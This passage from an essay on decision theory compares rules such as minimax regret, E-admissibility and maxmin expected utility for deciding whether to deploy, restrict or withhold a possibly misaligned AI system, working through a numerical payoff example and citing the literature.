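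Restriction might instead make a catastrophe less likely but no smaller, which maximin does not count as an improvement. The Hurwicz rule does even worse if it uses payoffs directly. It favors full deployment for every w below 1, because the worst cases are equal and full deployment has the better best case. The version that uses expected utilities does count the improvement. If restriction cut a misaligned system's chance of causing a loss of 10,000 from certainty to one in ten, the average losses would still be 10,000 under full deployment and 1,000 under restricted deployment, and the answers would be the same as before. Anyone who applies the Hurwicz rule to catastrophic risks should therefore use expected utilities, which requires estimating how much each restriction lowers the chance of catastrophe.

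The safeguards in both models also depend on conditions that a deployed system may not meet. Dworczak and Smolin assume that a person makes the final decision, but an AI agent that acts on its own produces no report to moderate. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the designer knows how much the inputs could reveal, even to an AI that can interpret them better than she can. If she overestimates the lower bound, she underestimates how bad the worst case is.

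## Minimising the largest regret

Regret is the amount by which an option falls short of the best one available in the same state:

regret of an option in a state = best payoff available in that state − the option's payoff

The minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. As Dominitz and Manski recount, Savage proposed it in a review of Wald's 1950 book. The rule doesn't concern the feeling of regret. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) interprets the largest regret as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay.

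In the running example, the best available payoff is 100 if the system is aligned and 0 if it is misaligned.

| Option | Regret if aligned | Regret if misaligned | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Restricted deployment | 70 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Withholding | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Minimax regret favours withholding, as maximin does, but unlike maximin it takes the size of the benefit into account. If full deployment of an aligned system were worth between 1,000 and 10,030 and nothing else changed, minimax regret would favour restricted deployment. Above 10,030, it would favour full deployment.

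### Manski's case for the rule

The econometrician Charles Manski has argued for minimax regret since 2004. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he says that it measures how much a lack of knowledge worsens a decision, whereas maximin considers only how bad the outcome could be. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) describes an option with a small largest regret as "uniformly near-optimal across all states". Withholding, for example, is never more than 100 short of the best choice. The rule needs a list of states and payoffs but no prior, so people who disagree about p, the probability of misalignment, can still apply it together. Manski doesn't claim that it finds the optimal choice. He thinks that when no option dominates the others, a decision-maker can only call a choice reasonable.

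He also likes that, when a choice between two options depends on data, the regret in each state is the probability of choosing wrongly multiplied by the loss from doing so. Suppose a regulator allows full deployment of every system that passes the audit and blocks every system that fails. With the example's audit, 1% of aligned systems fail, which gives a regret of 1, but 98% of misaligned systems pass, which gives a regret of 9,800. Always withholding has a largest regret of 100. Following the audit would be better only if misaligned systems passed less than 1% of the time.

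Manski contrasts this with the usual statistical tests in medicine. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one and a 10–20% chance of rejecting one that is better, however much harm each error does. An audit built to those standards might pass 5% of misaligned systems and fail 20% of aligned ones. It would be far more informative than the example's audit, but its regret would be 500 if the system is misaligned and 20 if it is aligned, so its largest regret would still exceed that of always withholding.

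A plan that minimises the largest regret before an audit can look wrong afterwards. Suppose a better audit passes 99% of aligned systems and only 0.5% of misaligned ones. Deploying only the systems that pass has a largest regret of 50, so it beats always withholding. But after a system passes, misalignment is still possible, and a regulator with no prior cannot say how much less probable it has become. The regrets are again 10,000 for full deployment and 100 for withholding, so the same rule now favours withholding the system that the regulator had planned to deploy.

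Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, find this kind of conflict in many realistic settings. They mention a drug regulator that publishes its approval conditions and then rejects a drug that meets them. Their remedy requires the decision-maker to assign probabilities to the possible results of a test, though not to the underlying states. A regulator that accepts the range from 0.1% to 10% can avoid the conflict another way, because passing the better audit would lower the top of the range to about 0.06%, where full deployment is clearly best.

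### Regret across the range of probabilities

Minimax regret can also use the evidence that p lies between 0.1% and 10%. An option's regret at each value of p is the highest expected utility available at that value minus the option's own expected utility. In the example, each option's regret is largest at one end of the range.

| Option | Regret at p = 0.1% | Regret at p = 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
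| Full deployment | 0 | 910 | 910 |
| Restricted deployment | 60.9 | 73 | 73 |
| Withholding | 89.9 | 0 | 89.9 |

This version favours restricted deployment, while maxmin expected utility favours withholding. Low estimates of p have no effect under maxmin, but here they count against withholding, which gives up 89.9 if the optimists are right. With the bottom of the range fixed at 0.1%, this version favours full deployment until the top reaches about 1.4%, then restricted deployment until it reaches about 11.6%, compared with 0.77% and 2.9% under maxmin.

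The result is sensitive to the lowest estimate, though. Raising that estimate from 0.1% to 0.3% would reduce the regret of withholding to about 70, and the rule would then select withholding.

The option this rule selects also depends on what each option is compared with. Lim and Park use a stricter standard, the choice of someone who knows whether the system is aligned. They calculate the regret in each state and average it using each prior. The largest regrets are then 1,000 for full deployment, 163 for restricted deployment and 99.9 for withholding, so withholding is best. The stricter standard adds the value of knowing the state to every option's regret. That value is 10 at p = 0.1% and 90 at p = 10%, so the pessimistic end of the range has more influence. With a single prior, both standards would select the same option, because every option's regret would rise by the same amount.

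The first standard seems more suitable when audits are uninformative, because a developer might have had a better-founded estimate of p but could not have known the state. Still, a regulator that adopts minimax regret for a range of probabilities would need to specify in advance which standard it uses, since the choice can determine whether a system reaches the market.

### Losses that would happen anyway

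In the competitor variant, where a rival deploys regardless, withholding reduces the loss from misalignment only from 10,000 to 9,950.

| Option | Regret if aligned | Regret if misaligned | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Withholding | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Minimax regret favours deploying, while maximin favours withholding. Most of the loss in the misaligned state happens under both options, so it cancels out when calculating regret, leaving only the loss of 50 that the developer's choice causes.

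Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, consider this a main attraction of the rule. If every option does badly in some disaster, maximin selects whichever does slightly less badly there, even if it does much worse everywhere else. Planners who minimise the largest regret also don't have to estimate costs that are the same for every option. For example, the cost of building a hydrogen network for home heating depends on the future but not on how much electricity generation a planner buys today. Similarly, the developer doesn't need to know whether the rival's misaligned system would cause a loss of ten thousand or a million, as long as its own system would add only 50.

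Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on problems with three options, two equally likely states, and costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was about 0.343 under maximin and 0.329 under minimax regret. The difference is small, and results from random costs of similar size are weak evidence about decisions where one possible loss is a hundred times the possible gain.

The cancellation depends on the claim that the rival will go ahead regardless, which developers have an interest in making. If withholding would also stop the rival, deploying would cause the full loss of 10,000, and minimax regret would favour withholding.

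With only two options and two states, the rule gives the same answer as expected utility with p set at 50%, because it compares the gain in one state directly with the loss in the other. Someone who rejects the principle of indifference may therefore distrust the claim that minimax regret needs no prior. But the equivalence doesn't hold in general. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options and three states in which the minimax regret choice doesn't maximise expected utility under any assignment of probabilities.

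### Deploying to a share of customers

A developer may be able to deploy a system to some customers and not others. Manski studies a similar choice for a health planner who has two treatments and doesn't know which is better. If the planner gives everyone the same treatment and it turns out to be the worse one, every patient is affected. Dividing the patients ensures that some get the worse treatment, but it limits the largest possible loss. Minimax regret divides the patients, whereas maximin assigns them all to one treatment.

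Suppose the developer gives the full system to a share s of its customers and withholds it from the rest, and suppose that gains and losses are proportional to the share. The regret is 100(1 − s) if the system is aligned and 10,000s if it is misaligned. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal:

s = 100 / (100 + 10,000) = 100/10,100, or about 1%

The largest regret is then 99, compared with 100 for withholding the system from everyone. If the two options have largest regrets of a and b, dividing the customers lowers the largest regret to ab/(a + b), a formula from *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022). Diversification therefore helps most when the two possible errors are about equally serious, in which case it halves the largest regret, and hardly helps when one is a hundred times as serious as the other. In the competitor variant, where the regrets are 50 and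 100, the developer would deploy to two-thirds of its customers and reduce the largest regret from 50 to about 33.

The same formula applies to a lottery that gives full deployment a 1% chance. But if the lottery selects full deployment and the system is misaligned, the loss is the full 10,000. Deploying to 1% of customers would limit the loss to about 100, provided that losses are proportional to the share of customers.

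Manski's model assumes that the treatment one person receives doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. This assumption is reasonable for many medical treatments, but it fails if even a small release can cause the whole loss, as with a system that copies itself to other computers. The regret in the misaligned state is then 10,000 for every share above zero, so minimising the largest regret means withholding the system from everyone.

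In an intermediate case, where the loss grew with the square root of the share of customers, deploying to 1% of them would risk a loss of 1,000, and the best share would fall to about one customer in ten thousand. A small release is therefore a useful compromise only if the developer can show that reaching fewer customers limits the harm.

### An option that nobody chooses

Suppose the developer in the competitor variant discovers a third option, an emergency programme that withholds the developer's system and pays for defences against the rival's. The programme is worth −500 if the developer's system is aligned and −9,850 if it is misaligned.

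| Option | Regret if aligned | Regret if misaligned | Largest regret | Largest regret without the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 0 | 150 | 150 | 50 |
| Withholding | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Emergency programme | 600 | 0 | 600 | – |

Minimax regret now favours withholding over deploying. The developer doesn't choose the programme, and expected utility would favour it only if p were above about 83%. The programme has raised the best payoff available in the misaligned state without changing the payoff of deploying or withholding.

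Minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a preference between two options should not depend on whether a third is available. Expected utility, maximin and maxmin expected utility all satisfy this condition. Critics have objected to the violation since Savage's original paper, and Anderson and Zachary add that the rule can produce cycles. With three scenarios, pairwise comparisons may rank y above x, z above y and x above z.

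The same problem affects the result for the range of probabilities, where the rule favoured restricted deployment with a largest regret of 73. If a law prohibited full deployment, which the rule had already rejected, the largest regret of withholding would fall from 89.9 to 29, and the rule would favour withholding instead. A regulator using the rule would therefore withhold the system if it ruled out full deployment first, but restrict it if it compared all three options at once. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a similar reversal for a player who knows only that the probability of her opponent's move is at least 25%.

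Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the best in at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax regret choice by adding another option with suitable payoffs. They are concerned with public planning, where competing firms propose the projects. In one of their examples, the planner would approve projects X and Y, but if someone also proposes project Z, the planner rejects Z and approves only Y. A developer that helps draw up a regulator's options could influence the decision in the same way.

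Adjusting the formula doesn't easily solve the problem. Anderson and Zachary show that, with at least three options, a rule that minimises any continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets satisfies independence only if it is equivalent to maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. They suggest measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one, which reduces the influence of adding extreme options. In the competitor variant, however, adding the emergency programme still changes the choice from deploying to withholding.

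Defenders reply that minimax regret satisfies a weaker form of independence, one of a set of conditions Jörg Stoye identified that together imply the rule. Under this condition, adding an option cannot change the choice among the existing options if, in every state, at least one of them is as good as the new one. As *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out, this prevents the decoy effect, in which a seller adds a clearly inferior product to make another look attractive. A new option can matter only if it would have been the best choice in some state, and defenders can argue that it is then relevant to how well the decision-maker could have done.

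They can also point out that the alternatives have faults. Maxmin, for example, violates the coin-toss independence axiom that Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) sets out the axioms for both rules and shows that regret keeps a version of the independence axiom in which the coin toss applies to the whole menu, but that its rankings, unlike maxmin's, depend on the menu.

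The reply about what was achievable doesn't work well for the emergency programme. The programme would have avoided another 100 of loss in the misaligned state, but deploying and withholding both miss that opportunity. Deploying is still 50 worse than withholding in that state and 100 better in the other, so adding the programme gives no reason to change their ranking. The weaker independence condition doesn't prevent that change either, because the programme is the best option if the system is misaligned.

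Knowing the range of p helps in this case. The programme isn't the best option for any p up to 10%, so adding it leaves deployment as the choice under the range version of the rule. But knowing the range doesn't help when full deployment is prohibited, because full deployment is the best option when p is 0.1%.

### Regret in planning under deep uncertainty

Planners often use regret to compare policies across many possible futures, as in the robust decision making that Farber recommends. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes several applications of regret to models that combine climate and economics, and describes minimax regret as less conservative than maximin. Manski and two colleagues used minimax regret in 2021 because several dozen groups run climate models and nobody can establish which is best. They treated every credible model as possibly correct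 instead of averaging the forecasts.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the rule to 100 versions of a model. For each version, the researchers calculate how far every candidate policy falls short of the best policy for that version. They then select the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall. They also consider the policy with the smallest average shortfall, but choosing by the average amounts to maximising expected utility with equal probabilities for all 100 versions, so it brings back the problem of how to divide up the possibilities.

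*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the rule to train AI systems. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in new situations. The proposed method looks for the policy whose largest expected regret is as small as possible, as if an adversary chose the situations where the system would fall furthest short. This might make misalignment less likely, but it doesn't address whether to deploy a system that may already be misaligned.

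In 2015 National Grid, Britain's electricity system operator, used minimax regret to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. Too little would risk power cuts, which it valued at £17,000 per megawatt-hour, and each surplus megawatt would waste about £49,000. It considered five main scenarios and 14 less central ones, such as an unusually severe winter, and recommended 47.8 gigawatts.

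Anderson and Zachary found that just two of the 19 scenarios determined this figure, both of them extreme cases from the less central group. Changing any of the other 17 would have had no effect unless it became more extreme than those two. They prove that no more than two scenarios determine the answer when planners choose a single quantity and the regrets have a suitably regular shape. National Grid examined the issue in detail in its 2017 report and kept the method, but in 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts was still concerned about how extreme the deciding scenarios were. Anderson and Zachary conclude that the method largely replaces the problem of choosing probabilities with that of choosing extreme scenarios.

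In the competitor variant, adding a single state can reverse the decision. The table assumes that the rival's system is misaligned whenever the developer's is. If a new state has only the developer's system misaligned, with deploying worth −10,000 and withholding worth 0, the largest regret of deploying rises from 50 to 10,000. The rule then favours withholding, however improbable the new state is. Adding a state with extreme benefits can have the opposite effect. If the original example gains a state in which full deployment is worth 20,000 and restricted deployment 6,000, the largest regrets become 10,000 for full deployment, 14,000 for restricted deployment and 20,000 for withholding, so the rule favours full deployment.

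Anderson and Zachary propose limiting this influence by requiring each extreme scenario to be no more probable than the main scenario it is based on. That may work for electricity, but it is too weak for the competitor variant. An added state no more probable than either of the original two could still have a probability as high as one-third, and the expected regret of deploying could then exceed 3,000. Deploying would become the better choice only if the developer could show that the added state's probability is below about 0.5%, which again requires a credible probability estimate.

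## Which options a set of probabilities permits

Maxmin expected utility, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret all turn a disputed range for p, the probability of misalignment, into one recommendation. Each adds something the evidence doesn't supply, such as a weight on the worst case. A more modest kind of rule discards only the options that do badly throughout the range and permits the rest. It suits people who think it can be reasonable to hold a range of probabilities without ever narrowing it to a single number.

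### Belief as a set of priors

The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley all hold this view. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) quotes them before arguing against them. Levi thought that a definite number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" given the available evidence. Joyce holds that a person's belief should consist of every probability assignment that the evidence does not exclude. Both points would apply even to someone with unlimited computing power who had the same evidence.

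One argument for sets is that they can reflect how much evidence supports an estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with a coin that nobody has seen tossed. A single probability of heads would be 50% for both, but a set can be narrow for the first coin and wide for the second. Similarly, an estimate of 1% for p might come from a record of thousands of comparable systems or from a guess. Expected utility treats these two estimates alike in today's decision, although defenders of single numbers correctly reply that the guess would change more when new evidence arrived.

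Sets of probabilities also distinguish being undecided from being indifferent. If a developer thought restricted deployment and withholding were exactly equal in value, adding 1 to the value of withholding would make her prefer it. If she is undecided because p could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, she remains undecided after the same change, since restricted deployment is still better whenever p is below about 2.8%.

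Levi also applied the idea to groups. Suppose one expert gives each of two AI systems a 0.1% chance of being misaligned, another gives each a 10% chance, and both experts treat the systems as independent. Averaging their estimates gives a 5.05% chance for each system and a 0.5% chance that both are misaligned, about twice what independence would imply. Under the averaged probabilities, misalignment in one system is therefore evidence of misalignment in the other, though neither expert believes this. That is reasonable for someone unsure which expert is right, but it misrepresents the group. A set containing both experts' priors preserves their agreement that the systems are independent.

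### What fixes the set

Joyce's formula leaves open what it takes for evidence to exclude a probability. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) discusses a principle, formulated by the philosopher Roger White, that the set should include every objective chance consistent with the evidence. Joyce's counterexample is an urn in which every coin biased towards one side has a partner equally biased towards the other. A coin drawn at random could have any bias, but the probability of each side is plainly one half. Joyce offered no replacement, and Mogensen concludes that there is no workable theory yet of how wide a set should be.

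Making the set as wide as possible doesn't solve the problem. If it included every value of p from 0 to 100%, even an excellent audit would leave it unchanged, because for any probability after the audit there is some prior that leads to it. Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and noted that evidence can still change slightly narrower sets. In the running example, passing an audit that few misaligned systems passed would lower the top of the range to far below 10%.

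Someone has to set limits before the evidence comes in, and there is no accepted method for doing so. Only the upper limit affected the deployment decision under maxmin, but the lower limit matters just as much for the rules below.

### Elga's argument for a single number

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person always has a single probability for each claim. He imagines two bets, offered in quick succession, that together guarantee a gain of $5. In a similar pair for the running example, a trader first offers the developer 3 for a ticket that commits her to pay him 100 if the system is misaligned. He then offers to sell her an identical ticket for 2. If she accepts both offers, she gains 1 whatever happens.

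Anyone with a single value of p accepts at least one of the two offers, because selling at 3 is worthwhile if p is below 3% and buying at 2 is worthwhile if p is above 2%. Someone whose p runs from 0.1% to 10% may decline both, since each offer has an expected loss for some values in that range. The cautious bettor, who avoided a sure loss by buying for no more than 0.1 and selling for no less than 10, misses the sure gain from accepting both. Elga thinks nobody who knew both offers were coming could rationally decline both.

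He considers rules that would prevent it, such as evaluating every bet at the midpoint of the range. But a person with a range of 10% to 80% would have to value a ticket with a $100 prize at exactly $45. If vague evidence can't justify an exact probability, it is hard to see how it could justify an exact price. In the running example the midpoint is 5.05%, so the rule would favour withholding.

Elga's argument has at least one exception, maxmin expected utility. Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga (2012) concedes the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. A developer who follows maxmin can look ahead to her second choice. If she has sold the first ticket, buying the second secures a gain of 1, while not buying has a lowest expected utility of −7. If she hasn't sold the first, buying the second has a lowest expected utility of −1.9,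 so she will decline. Selling therefore leads to 1 and not selling leads to 0, so she sells the first ticket and then buys the second. Elga adds that maxmin can have the odd consequence of requiring people to pay to avoid relevant information.

Other replies accept that someone may decline both offers. Levi thought that nobody is obliged to use the same probability in two separate decisions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about how a rational person handles a sequence of choices. For instance, the developer could compare whole plans, and accepting both offers dominates declining both. But whether she should buy the second ticket might then depend on an offer she has already declined, which seems strange for someone who cares only about the money.

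The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the same argument could be made about any options people cannot compare. Someone who cannot compare two careers or two works of art can also make a series of choices that leaves them worse off, but that hardly shows that everything is comparable.

Even if Elga is right, the dispute over p remains. His argument requires each person to have a definite probability, but he notes that it doesn't require people with the same evidence to have the same one. It therefore doesn't rule out one expert holding 0.1% and another 10%. A regulator acting on behalf of people who disagree still has to deal with a set of priors.

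### Three tests for discarding options

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares three ways to narrow a menu using a set of priors.

- An option is **E-admissible** if it has the highest expected utility for at least one prior in the set.
- An option is **maximal** if no single alternative has a higher expected utility for every prior in the set.
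- **Interval dominance** discards an option only if its highest expected utility is below another option's lowest.

E-admissibility is the strictest of the three rules. Every E-admissible option is also maximal, and interval dominance permits every maximal option. When there are only two options, E-admissibility and maximality permit the same ones.

With p from 0.1% to 10%, full deployment, restricted deployment and withholding are all E-admissible, because each is best for some value of p in that range. To show how the tests differ, suppose the developer adds a fourth option, wider deployment, which relaxes some of the restrictions. It is worth +60 if the system is aligned and −5,200 if it is misaligned.

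| p | Full deployment | Wider deployment | Restricted deployment | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89.9 | 54.7 | 29.0 | 0 |
| 1% | −1.0 | 7.4 | 19.7 | 0 |
| 10% | −910 | −466 | −73 | 0 |

Wider deployment isn't best at any value of p, so it is not E-admissible. It is still maximal, because no single alternative beats it throughout the range. Full deployment beats it only when p is below about 0.83%, restricted deployment only when p is above about 0.71%, and withholding only when p is above about 1.14%.

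Different ranges give these results:

| Range of p | E-admissible | Maximal | Survives interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.5% | Full | Full | Full, wider |
| 1% to 2% | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| 3% to 10% | Withholding | Withholding | Withholding |
| 0.1% to 10% | Full, restricted, withholding | All four | All four |

Interval dominance can fail to rule out an option that is worse than another at every p. In the first row, full deployment beats wider deployment at every p up to 0.5%, but wider deployment survives because the test compares full deployment at its worst (49.5) with wider deployment at its best (54.7), even though these occur at different values of p. The problem is clearer in the competitor variant, in which a rival deploys regardless. Deploying is better than withholding for every p in the disputed range, so withholding is neither E-admissible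 nor maximal. It still survives interval dominance because its highest expected utility (−9.95) exceeds the lowest for deploying (−910). Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a quick first screen when there are many options, since it needs far fewer comparisons.

The choice between E-admissibility and maximality is closer. Troffaes points out that a lottery can beat an option that is maximal but not E-admissible. Here, a lottery with a 45% chance of full deployment and a 55% chance of restricted deployment averages 61.5 if the system is aligned and −5,050 if it is misaligned, both better than wider deployment. No lottery can beat an E-admissible option at every prior.

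Mogensen prefers maximality, on balance. He objects that E-admissibility does not depend only on comparing options in pairs. It would permit wider deployment if the developer compared that option with any one of the others alone, but it rules out wider deployment when the others are available together. He also thinks maximality better fits the common choices in Ellsberg's urn, because no single prior supports both strict preferences. This second advantage seems slight, because the tests agree when there are only two options. If someone faces the two pairs of bets separately, both tests permit the common choices.

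E-admissibility seems the better test for a deployment decision. It permits an option only if at least one informed person with a probability in the range would choose it, and none would choose wider deployment. But part of the argument for E-admissibility no longer applies if the developer can neither use a lottery nor split its customers in a way that has the same effect.

### Permissiveness

All three tests permit more options as the range of probabilities widens. That is sensible as an account of what the evidence supports, but it is awkward for safety, because the more people disagree about whether a system is dangerous, the harder it becomes to call any decision about it a mistake, including full deployment. A range from 0.7% to 3%, much narrower than 0.1% to 10%, is enough to permit all three original options.

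All three options remain E-admissible whether the system passes or fails the uninformative audit. To rule out full deployment, a result would have to raise the bottom of the range from 0.1% to about 0.77%. Such a result would have to be nearly eight times as probable for a misaligned system as for an aligned one, but a fail in the example is only twice as probable.

This rule also reverses the burden of argument under maxmin, where a pessimist needed one credible estimate above 2.9% to block both kinds of deployment. An optimist now needs one credible estimate below 0.77% to make full deployment permissible, and a pessimist has to discredit every such estimate. A developer that wanted permission to deploy could therefore gain from prolonging the disagreement.

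The same set of priors permits the regulator to block the system and the developer to release it, so permitting an option does not amount to approving it. If the regulator treats "permissible" as a reason not to act, the legal default decides the outcome. The system is released if the law lets developers deploy unless a regulator acts, and stays off the market if they need a licence.

### Cluelessness

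Mogensen shows how far permissiveness can go by comparing two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it saves a young child's life for about $4,500 on average. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 per wish. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources, regard the Against Malaria Foundation as clearly better.

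But saving lives has indirect effects. It may increase the population or, if parents respond by having fewer children, reduce it. A larger population may damage the environment or speed up innovation. Either could slightly change the probability of human extinction, and that change could outweigh the lives saved directly because so many future lives depend on it. Nobody knows whether these effects would raise or lower that probability overall, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

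Mogensen argues that a reasonable set of priors will therefore include some under which Make-A-Wish does more good. If so, maximality does not require anyone to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation. He admits he can't prove the set is that wide and relies partly on intuition. He is inclined to think that effective altruists are right to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, but he knows of no convincing decision theory that supports this preference without understating the uncertainty.

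E-admissibility might avoid this result. Suppose a prior makes bed nets look harmful because it predicts damaging population growth. Under that prior, a charity that funds family planning would presumably do more good than Make-A-Wish. If there is a better alternative like this for every prior that counts against bed nets, Make-A-Wish is never the best choice and E-admissibility forbids it, just as it forbids wider deployment. Mogensen doubts whether suitable alternatives exist, because their indirect effects are uncertain too.

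The running example avoids cluelessness only by setting the value of withholding at exactly 0. In practice, withholding might give researchers time to improve safety, or it might shift customers to a less careful company. Suppose these effects could make it worth anything from −50 to +50. When p ranged from 3% to 10%, withholding was the only permissible option. Now restricted deployment is also permissible, because at p = 3% it is worth −0.9, better than −50. So uncertainty about indirect effects can make an option permissible that the range of p alone had ruled out. Full deployment is still ruled out, however uncertain the value of withholding is, because restricted deployment is better at every p from 3% to 10%.

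One response is to reject sets of priors altogether. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Elga's title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses his argument to dismiss the claim that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer one action to another. Rejecting a view of belief because it leads to inconvenient conclusions about action looks like motivated reasoning, but the two bets at least support Elga's argument independently of those conclusions.

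Another response keeps the set but gives its priors unequal weights. Under maximality, one far-fetched prior can block a preference that all the others support. A decision-maker could instead weight each prior. Exact weights would produce a single value of p and bring back the original dispute, but rough weights avoid that. If the decision-maker can say only that the 10% estimate deserves between a tenth and a quarter of the weight, and the 0.1% estimate the rest, the average lies between about 1.1% and 2.6%, and restricted deployment is the only E-admissible option. This approach is promising where people can agree on rough weights, but they would need to agree before seeing which option the weights lead to.

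### Levi's second step

Levi thought that E-admissibility could leave a choice unsettled, so his rule discards every option that isn't E-admissible and then applies further tests that depend on the decision-maker's values. In a common version, the second step applies maxmin to the remaining options.

The order of Levi's two steps can change which option is chosen. In an example from Troffaes, a coin has a probability of heads between 28% and 70%. One option pays 2.35 whatever happens, and maxmin selects it because its lowest expected payoff is the highest on the menu. A second option pays 3 for heads and 2 for tails, and a third pays 4 for tails only. A lottery that gives the second option an 80% chance and the third a 20% chance averages 2.4 whichever side comes up, so the sure 2.35 is not best under any prior and Levi's first step discards it. The second step selects the option that pays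 3 or 2, whose lowest expected payoff is 2.28. If no lottery is available, a cautious person might reasonably prefer the sure 2.35.

In the running example, the developer withholds the system under Levi's rule. The first step makes no difference here, because maxmin always selects the option that is best at the top of the range, and that option is E-admissible by definition. Levi's rule therefore depends on the disputed upper limit just as maxmin does. In the competitor variant, only deploying passes the first step, so the developer deploys.

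The second step is also open to argument. Mogensen accepts that maxmin's pessimism may be rationally permissible but doubts that it is rationally required. A decision-maker who worried more about missed benefits could instead use minimax regret across the range, and would then choose restricted deployment. Levi's rule makes this choice of values explicit, which helps a regulator that has to justify its decisions, but choosing a second test may be at least as controversial as choosing p.

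### More confidence for higher stakes

The economist and philosopher Brian Hill adds a measure of confidence to the set of priors. His *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2019) defends the idea that people should rely on a belief only if they hold it with enough confidence for the decision at hand. They need more confidence when the stakes are higher.

Higher confidence requires a wider set of probabilities, so the sets form a series, each inside the next. Suppose, for illustration, that experts have low confidence that p lies between 1% and 2%, and high confidence only that it lies between 0.1% and 10%. A low-stakes decision can use the narrow range, but a high-stakes decision must use the wide one. Under maxmin, the narrow range favours restricted deployment and the wide range favours withholding.

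Dividing every payoff in the table by 100 would not change which option is best under expected utility at a given p, or under maxmin for a given range. Under Hill's approach, however, the smaller stakes could justify using the narrow range, so a developer might release a minor product on evidence that would be too weak for releasing a powerful system.

The developer needs to pair this approach with a cautious rule. With E-admissibility alone, raising the stakes would widen the range and so permit more options. Only restricted deployment would be permissible at low stakes, but full deployment would also become permissible at high stakes.

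Some scientific bodies already report confidence in a usable form. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) cites an example from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The panel has high confidence that long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C.

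Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, argues that the approach helps regulators by separating beliefs from values. Experts can report how confident they are in each range, while officials decide how much confidence a given level of stakes requires. Because one person's high confidence may be another's medium confidence, Hill proposes a common scale.

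Experts who disagree about p may well agree that nobody should be confident it is below 2%, so that input is less contested than p itself. But Hill's approach requires high confidence when a catastrophe is possible, and the range experts can support with high confidence is the widest, so the decision again depends on where that range ends. The approach therefore seems most useful for deciding which lower-stakes releases can go ahead on weaker evidence.

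### Settling for good enough

Analysts who use robust decision making, the RAND method of testing policies across many possible futures, often recommend robust satisficing. Instead of looking for the best option, the decision-maker sets an acceptable result and chooses the option that achieves it under the widest range of assumptions. Applied to expected utility, the rule gives these results:

| Lowest acceptable expected utility | Full deployment acceptable | Restricted deployment acceptable | Withholding acceptable | Choice |
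|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p up to 0.99% | p up to 2.9% | Always | Withholding |
| 10 | p up to 0.89% | p up to 1.9% | Never | Restricted deployment |
| 25 | p up to 0.74% | p up to 0.49% | Never | Full deployment |

Setting a higher acceptable level leads to a riskier choice. A developer that needs a large gain to survive would set a high level and deploy fully, while a regulator that wanted only to avoid an expected loss would set it at 0 and withhold the system. People may find it easier to discuss what result they would accept than what p is, and evidence about a company's finances or a society's needs can inform that discussion. But in this example the developer and the regulator have opposing interests in where the level is set.

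It is also unclear whether the rule avoids probabilities. In the table, every acceptable range starts at the lowest value of p, so it is obvious which is widest. The comparison would be harder if an emergency programme were acceptable only when p was between 3% and 10%, and restricted deployment only when p was between 0.1% and 1.9%. The programme's range would be wider in percentage points (7 against 1.8), but restricted deployment's would be wider as a ratio (19-fold against about 3.3-fold). To say which option is more robust, the decision-maker has to decide how much each part of the range of p counts, which comes close to assigning probabilities to it.

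Another doubt about the rule is that it allows someone to settle for an acceptable result when a better one is available. As stated, it treats two options as equal if both are acceptable throughout the range, even if one does better at every p. First discarding options that are not maximal would fix that, but it would not help with the deployment decision, where all three options are maximal and the choice between them still depends on the acceptable level.

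## Formal versions of the precautionary principle

People who want a regulator to hold back a system despite the dispute over p, the probability of misalignment, often appeal to the precautionary principle. It emerged in West Germany in the 1970s in response to acid rain, the pollution of the North Sea and other large environmental problems. More than twenty definitions now exist, ranging from some that would hardly constrain an AI developer to others that would stop it from releasing anything.

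### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

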